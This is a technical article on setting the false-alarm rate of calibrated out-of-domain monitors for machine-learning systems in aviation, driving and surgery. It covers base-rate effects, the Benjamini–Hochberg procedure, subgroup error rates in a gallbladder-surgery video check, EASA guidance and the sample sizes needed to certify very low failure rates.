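A collision-avoidance monitor that checks one state per second makes 3,600 decisions an hour. In ordinary conditions, an alpha of 5% allows an average of 180 false alarms an hour, and an alpha of 0.1% allows 3.6. The designer would need an alpha of 1 in 360,000 to limit the average to one false alarm in 100 hours.

These averages hold even if successive inputs depend on each other, but dependence changes how the alarms are spread out. If neighbouring states have similar scores, the 180 false alarms could come as three episodes of a minute each instead of one alarm every 20 seconds.

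The number of calibration inputs limits how low alpha can be. The average guarantee requires at least 1/α − 1 of them. Even if Christensen and colleagues had used all 622,110 recorded VCAS states for calibration and none for fitting, the lowest false alarm rate they could have guaranteed on average would be one in 173 hours.

Out-of-domain conditions often last longer than one decision, which makes a low alpha easier to accept. If a monitor catches only 46% of individual out-of-domain inputs and the scores are independent, it would miss all ten inputs of a ten-second episode only 0.2% of the time. Scores within an episode are usually similar, so the real figure will be higher, and the designer should measure detection per episode as well as per input.

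### How many alarms are real

Suppose 1% of inputs are out-of-domain, and a monitor with a 5% false-alarm rate catches 80% of them. Out of 10,000 inputs, 100 are out-of-domain and the monitor flags 80 of these. It also flags 5% of the 9,900 in-domain inputs, which is 495. Only 80 of the 575 alarms, or about 14%, are real.

Bayes' rule gives the same result for any rates. If π is the share of inputs that are out-of-domain and d is the share of these that the monitor catches, then

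P(out-of-domain, given an alarm) = πd / [πd + (1 − π)α]

With the numbers above, this is 0.008 / (0.008 + 0.0495), or 13.9%. If out-of-domain inputs were a hundred times rarer, only about one alarm in 600 would be real. Lowering alpha to 0.1% would raise the share of real alarms from 14% to 89% if the monitor still caught 80% of out-of-domain inputs, but it would usually catch fewer because a lower alpha requires a higher threshold.

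Operators often care more about the share of alarms that are false than about the share of ordinary inputs that raise an alarm. The expected value of the first share is called the false discovery rate. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which Hennhöfer and colleagues include in their software, limits this rate to a chosen level q. It sorts the conformal p-values of a batch of m inputs and finds the largest k for which the kth smallest p-value is at most kq/m. It then flags the k inputs with the smallest p-values. In their demonstration on a standard anomaly-detection data set with q = 20%, false alarms made up 18% of the flagged inputs, and the detector found 99% of the anomalies.

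The procedure needs fine-grained p-values. Flagging ten inputs in a batch of 1,000 at a q of 20% requires all ten p-values to be at most 0.002, which is only possible with at least 499 calibration inputs. The procedure also needs the whole batch before it can flag any inputs. Versions for inputs that arrive one at a time are more conservative, since they can't use later p-values.

### Reading alpha off a curve

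To see how many more out-of-domain inputs the monitor would miss at a lower alpha, the designer can plot the detection rate against the false-alarm rate for every threshold. The plot requires in-domain inputs that weren't used for fitting and examples of the out-of-domain inputs that matter most. Neither group should come from the calibration or test set.

The table uses the earlier example, in which in-domain scores are normally distributed with mean 0 and out-of-domain scores with mean 3. Again, 1% of inputs are out-of-domain. The last two columns give the total harm from errors per 10,000 inputs, counting each missed detection as 10 or 100 false alarms.

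| Alpha | Detection rate | Alarms that are real | Cost if a miss equals 10 false alarms | Cost if a miss equals 100 false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 96% | 9% | 1,030 | 1,420 |
| 5% | 91% | 16% | 580 | 1,370 |
| 1% | 75% | 43% | 350 | 2,600 |
| 0.1% | 46% | 82% | 550 | 5,370 |

Each cost is 9,900 × α plus 100 × (1 − d) times the cost of a miss. Among these four values, an alpha of 1% is cheapest in the first case and 5% in the second. The exact optima are 1.2% and 6.7%. They lie where the slope of the curve equals

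(1 − π) × cost of a false alarm / (π × cost of a missed detection)

Raising alpha is worthwhile until the curve flattens to this slope, because up to that point the extra false alarms prevent enough misses to justify them. The break-even slope depends equally on how common out-of-domain inputs are and how many false alarms a miss equals. If a miss equals 100 false alarms but only 0.1% of inputs are out-of-domain, the best alpha is again about 1.2%.

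Designers often can't quantify the harm of a missed detection, and they seldom know π, but they can start from the number of alarms people can handle. If an operator can investigate 36 false alarms an hour and the monitor makes one decision a second, alpha can be at most about 1%, where the curve shows a detection rate of 75%. If that is too low, the monitor needs a better score, because any other alpha would mean more false alarms or more misses.

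The designer should choose alpha before opening the test set. Suppose the aim is to catch 90% of foggy images, and the test set has 100 of them. A monitor with a true catch rate of 85% has about a 10% chance of catching at least 90 in the test. If the designer keeps lowering alpha while the test count stays at 90 or more, each step is another chance for a monitor that falls short of the target to pass by luck. Choosing alpha after looking at the calibration scores causes a similar problem for the false-alarm guarantee, unless the designer uses a correction that covers every alpha at once, such as the one from Bates and colleagues.

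Xiang, Yu and Xu (2026), in *When accuracy hides risk*, show how a team can document that it chose its error limits before seeing the test labels. They set error limits and thresholds for a check on surgical videos, then computed digital fingerprints of 34 files, including the protocol, code and thresholds. They downloaded the test labels only after that, and they ran the test once. No outside party timestamped the fingerprints, so readers still have to trust the team about the order of events.

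### What alpha does not mean

Several statements resemble the false-alarm guarantee but are wrong. The first three corrections use the example where alpha is 5%, the detection rate is 80% and 1% of inputs are out-of-domain.

- "An alarm has a 5% chance of being false." Alpha is the share of in-domain inputs that trigger an alarm, not the share of alarms that are false. In the example, 86% of alarms are false.
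- "An accepted input has a 5% chance of being out-of-domain." The monitor accepts 9,405 in-domain inputs and 20 out-of-domain ones, so the chance is 0.2%. If 30% of inputs were out-of-domain, it would be 8.3%. Alpha alone determines neither figure.
- "The monitor will flag 5% of all inputs." It flags 5.75% in the example, and would flag 27.5% if 30% of inputs were out-of-domain. A high alarm rate can therefore mean that the monitor is working.
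- "An input with a p-value of 0.02 has a 2% chance of being in-domain." The p-value means that at most 2% of in-domain inputs would look this strange. With the normally distributed scores in the table and 1% of inputs out-of-domain, an input with a p-value of 0.02 is still in-domain with a probability of about 95%.
- "95% of journeys will be free of false alarms." The limit applies to each input. A promise about whole journeys requires calibration by run.

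The limit applies to in-domain inputs as a whole, and assuming that it holds for every subgroup is another common mistake. If a group makes up a share g of in-domain inputs, its false-alarm rate can be as high as α/g without exceeding the limit. For a group that makes up 10% of these inputs, an α of 5% allows a rate of 50%.

### When errors gather in one group

Xiang and colleagues found this problem in keyhole surgery to remove the gallbladder. Before clipping anything, surgeons should establish the "critical view of safety", a clear view of the anatomy that helps them avoid injuring the bile duct. An automated check analyzes the video and either confirms the view or flags it for the surgeon to verify. The study's alpha limits the share of videos with an insufficient view that the check wrongly confirms. A high score leads to a confirmation, so the calibration works as it does for false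 alarms, but with these videos in place of in-domain inputs.

Three experts rated each video, and the reference label followed the majority on each of three criteria. Some videos were labeled insufficient although one expert had judged them sufficient, and Xiang and colleagues call these "disputed".

With the ordinary conformal rule and an alpha of 10%, the check falsely confirmed 25 of 238 insufficient test videos (10.5%), close to the limit. But it falsely confirmed 8 of the 39 disputed videos (21%), compared with 17 of the 199 others (8.5%). With so few disputed videos, the 95% interval for their rate is wide, from 9% to 37%.

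A delta would not have fixed this. In the development data, a threshold that kept the overall rate below 10% with high probability reduced the rate for disputed videos only from 21% to 18%. A more accurate score can make the problem worse, because disputed videos resemble sufficient ones and the score places both near the top. Xiang and colleagues model the three experts as a random draw from a larger pool. They prove that, in this model, the rule that confirms the most sufficient videos at a fixed overall error rate also confirms the most disputed ones.

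Disputed videos made up 27% of the insufficient training videos. If the overall rate stays at 10% while the rate for the other insufficient videos falls from 6% to 3%, the rate for disputed videos has to rise from 21% to 29%. Similarly, as an out-of-domain monitor's score improves, a growing share of the false alarms that alpha allows may come from rare but ordinary conditions, such as snow in a region where it seldom snows.

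Xiang and colleagues chose one threshold that met the limit for every group they wanted to protect, including videos on which three experts disagreed and the largest groups by country and equipment vendor. They used the most permissive threshold at which every group's *Learn then Test* p-value was at most a delta of 10%. They could not calibrate a separate threshold for each group, because nobody knows during an operation whether three experts would disagree about the video.

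With this threshold, the check falsely confirmed 2 of the 39 disputed test videos and 7 of all 238 insufficient ones. But it confirmed only 10% of sufficient videos on time, down from 35%. The result for disputed videos is encouraging but doesn't establish that their false confirmation rate is below 10%, since the one-sided 95% upper bound is 15%.

The smallest group limits how low alpha can be. At a delta of 10%, each group needs at least 22 cases for an alpha of 10%, 45 for 5% and 230 for 1%. The 135 disputed training videos therefore supported an alpha of 10% or 5%, but none below about 1.7%, even though there were 495 insufficient videos in total.

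The study also shows the base-rate problem in practice. With the stricter threshold, the check falsely confirmed only 3% of insufficient test videos, yet 7 of its 15 confirmations were wrong, because only about a fifth of the test videos were sufficient and the check confirmed few of those. Xiang and colleagues tried to limit the share of wrong confirmations directly, but in the development data no threshold could guarantee a limit of even 30%.

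### Whether regulators fix the number

Issue 02 of EASA's concept paper, published in 2024, sets objectives for domain monitoring. The system should be able to monitor whether its inputs are within the ODD, "both in terms of input parameter range and distribution", and whether its outputs stay within the specified performance and confidence limits. The applicant should ensure that the results are recorded. Checking a distribution requires a statistical monitor, but the objectives do not specify an alpha or a beta for it. The recordings would at least let an operator compare the alarm rate in service with the rate the designer expected.

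Proposed Issue 03, a non-binding document that EASA (2026) opened for comment until 12 August, extends the guidance to reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and systems that operate without a human present. According to *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a blog post on its opening chapters, EASA accepts that nobody can verify every behaviour of a learned system and aims instead for "bounded and managed uncertainty". The depth of scrutiny depends on how much damage a failure could cause.

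EASA (2026), a paper for a September conference of Asian and Pacific aviation authorities, lists questions that authorities could ask applicants. One is how applicants detect and manage data drift after deployment, but the paper gives no number for this. Binding rules are still in preparation. EASA proposed detailed specifications in November 2025 in response to the European Union's AI Act.

Engineers sometimes write the requirement as if the monitor made no errors. *Towards On-Board Implementation of ML-Based Helicopter Weight Estimator* (2026) describes a system that estimates a helicopter's weight from 14 flight parameters. Its monitor must output "valid" when the inputs are in the ODD and "invalid" otherwise, according to a set of rules. Fixed limits on each parameter can meet such a requirement exactly, but a calibrated monitor rejects some valid inputs by design, so its requirement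 has to state an alpha.

*Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* gives aviation's well-known target for transport aircraft of at most one catastrophic failure condition in a billion flight hours. This target applies to the aircraft, and it constrains missed detections more directly than false alarms. Suppose an aircraft meets out-of-domain conditions once in 1,000 hours, the monitor misses 5% of these episodes, and one miss in 100 leads to a catastrophe. The catastrophe rate is then 0.001 × 0.05 × 0.01, or 5 in 10 million hours, which is 500 times the target. Alpha does not appear in this calculation, and would matter for the target only if the response to a false alarm were dangerous, such as switching off a system that the crew needs.

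### A proposal to certify by sampling

Levy and Perl (2026), in *Bounding the Black Box*, want authorities to fix a number. They argue that the AI Act and similar frameworks demand acceptable risk without defining it, and they propose two stages. First, an authority publicly sets an acceptable failure probability and the range of input variations that the system must handle. Then the developer samples the system's behaviour to show that its failure rate is below the limit. (They write delta for the acceptable failure probability and alpha for the chance that the statistical bound is wrong.)

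The first stage has the advantage of making someone state and defend the acceptable risk before seeing any results. A monitor's alpha should also be chosen before seeing results. The second stage runs into trouble with the example's limit of one failure in a billion operating hours for a car's emergency braking system.

Suppose a tester observes n independent cases without a failure. To show with 99% confidence that the failure rate is at most one in a billion, n must satisfy

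(1 − 10⁻⁹)ⁿ ≤ 0.01

This gives n ≥ ln(100)/10⁻⁹, or about 4.6 billion cases. A single failure would raise the number to about 6.6 billion. If each case is an hour of driving, 10,000 cars would have to drive continuously for more than 50 years to reach 4.6 billion.

Levy and Perl propose to calculate the sample size with Hoeffding's inequality, but they don't give the result. The inequality adds a margin of √[ln(100)/(2n)] to the observed failure rate. Even with no failures, reducing this margin to one in a billion takes

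n ≥ ln(100) / (2 × 10⁻¹⁸)

or about 2.3 billion billion cases. That is 500 million times as many as the exact calculation requires. A simulator that ran a million cases per second would need about 73,000 years. The difference arises because Hoeffding's margin shrinks with the square root of n however rare failures are, while the exact bound for a test without failures shrinks in proportion to 1/n. Levy and Perl acknowledge that the inequality is conservative and could make developers abandon systems that are safe enough.

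The method tries to get more information from each sample by fitting a curve. It makes random changes to an input, records the network's highest confidence in any wrong answer after each change, and checks whether these values follow a normal distribution, transforming them if necessary. It then uses the fitted distribution to calculate how often the values would exceed a critical level. A probability of one in a billion corresponds to six standard deviations from the mean, far beyond any value in a sample of ordinary size.

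Suppose one change in a million triggers a failure unrelated to the normal distribution. A sample of 1,000 changes has only a 0.1% chance of including one, so the fit could look perfect even though the true failure rate was a thousand times the limit of one in a billion. Levy and Perl recognise that missing a narrow but catastrophic weakness would falsely certify an unsafe system. The accuracy they report is also much too coarse for this limit. In one test on a language model, their method estimated a success rate of 94.44% when the exact value was 94.61%, an error more than a million times larger than one in a billion.

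Engineers can calculate very low failure rates by combining safeguards. If three independent safeguards each fail once in 1,000 cases, all three fail together once in a billion. About 4,600 failure-free cases are enough to support each safeguard's rate with 99% confidence, but these tests don't show that the safeguards are independent. If heavy snow makes all three fail once in a million cases, the combined rate is at least one in a million. The argument for independence has to come from an analysis of the design.

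The certificate would also depend on an out-of-domain monitor. Levy and Perl limit the certificate to a specified range of conditions and rely on the monitor to detect when the system leaves that range and trigger a fallback. The risk in operation therefore includes failures in out-of-domain conditions that the monitor misses, which the certificate's stated failure rate doesn't cover.
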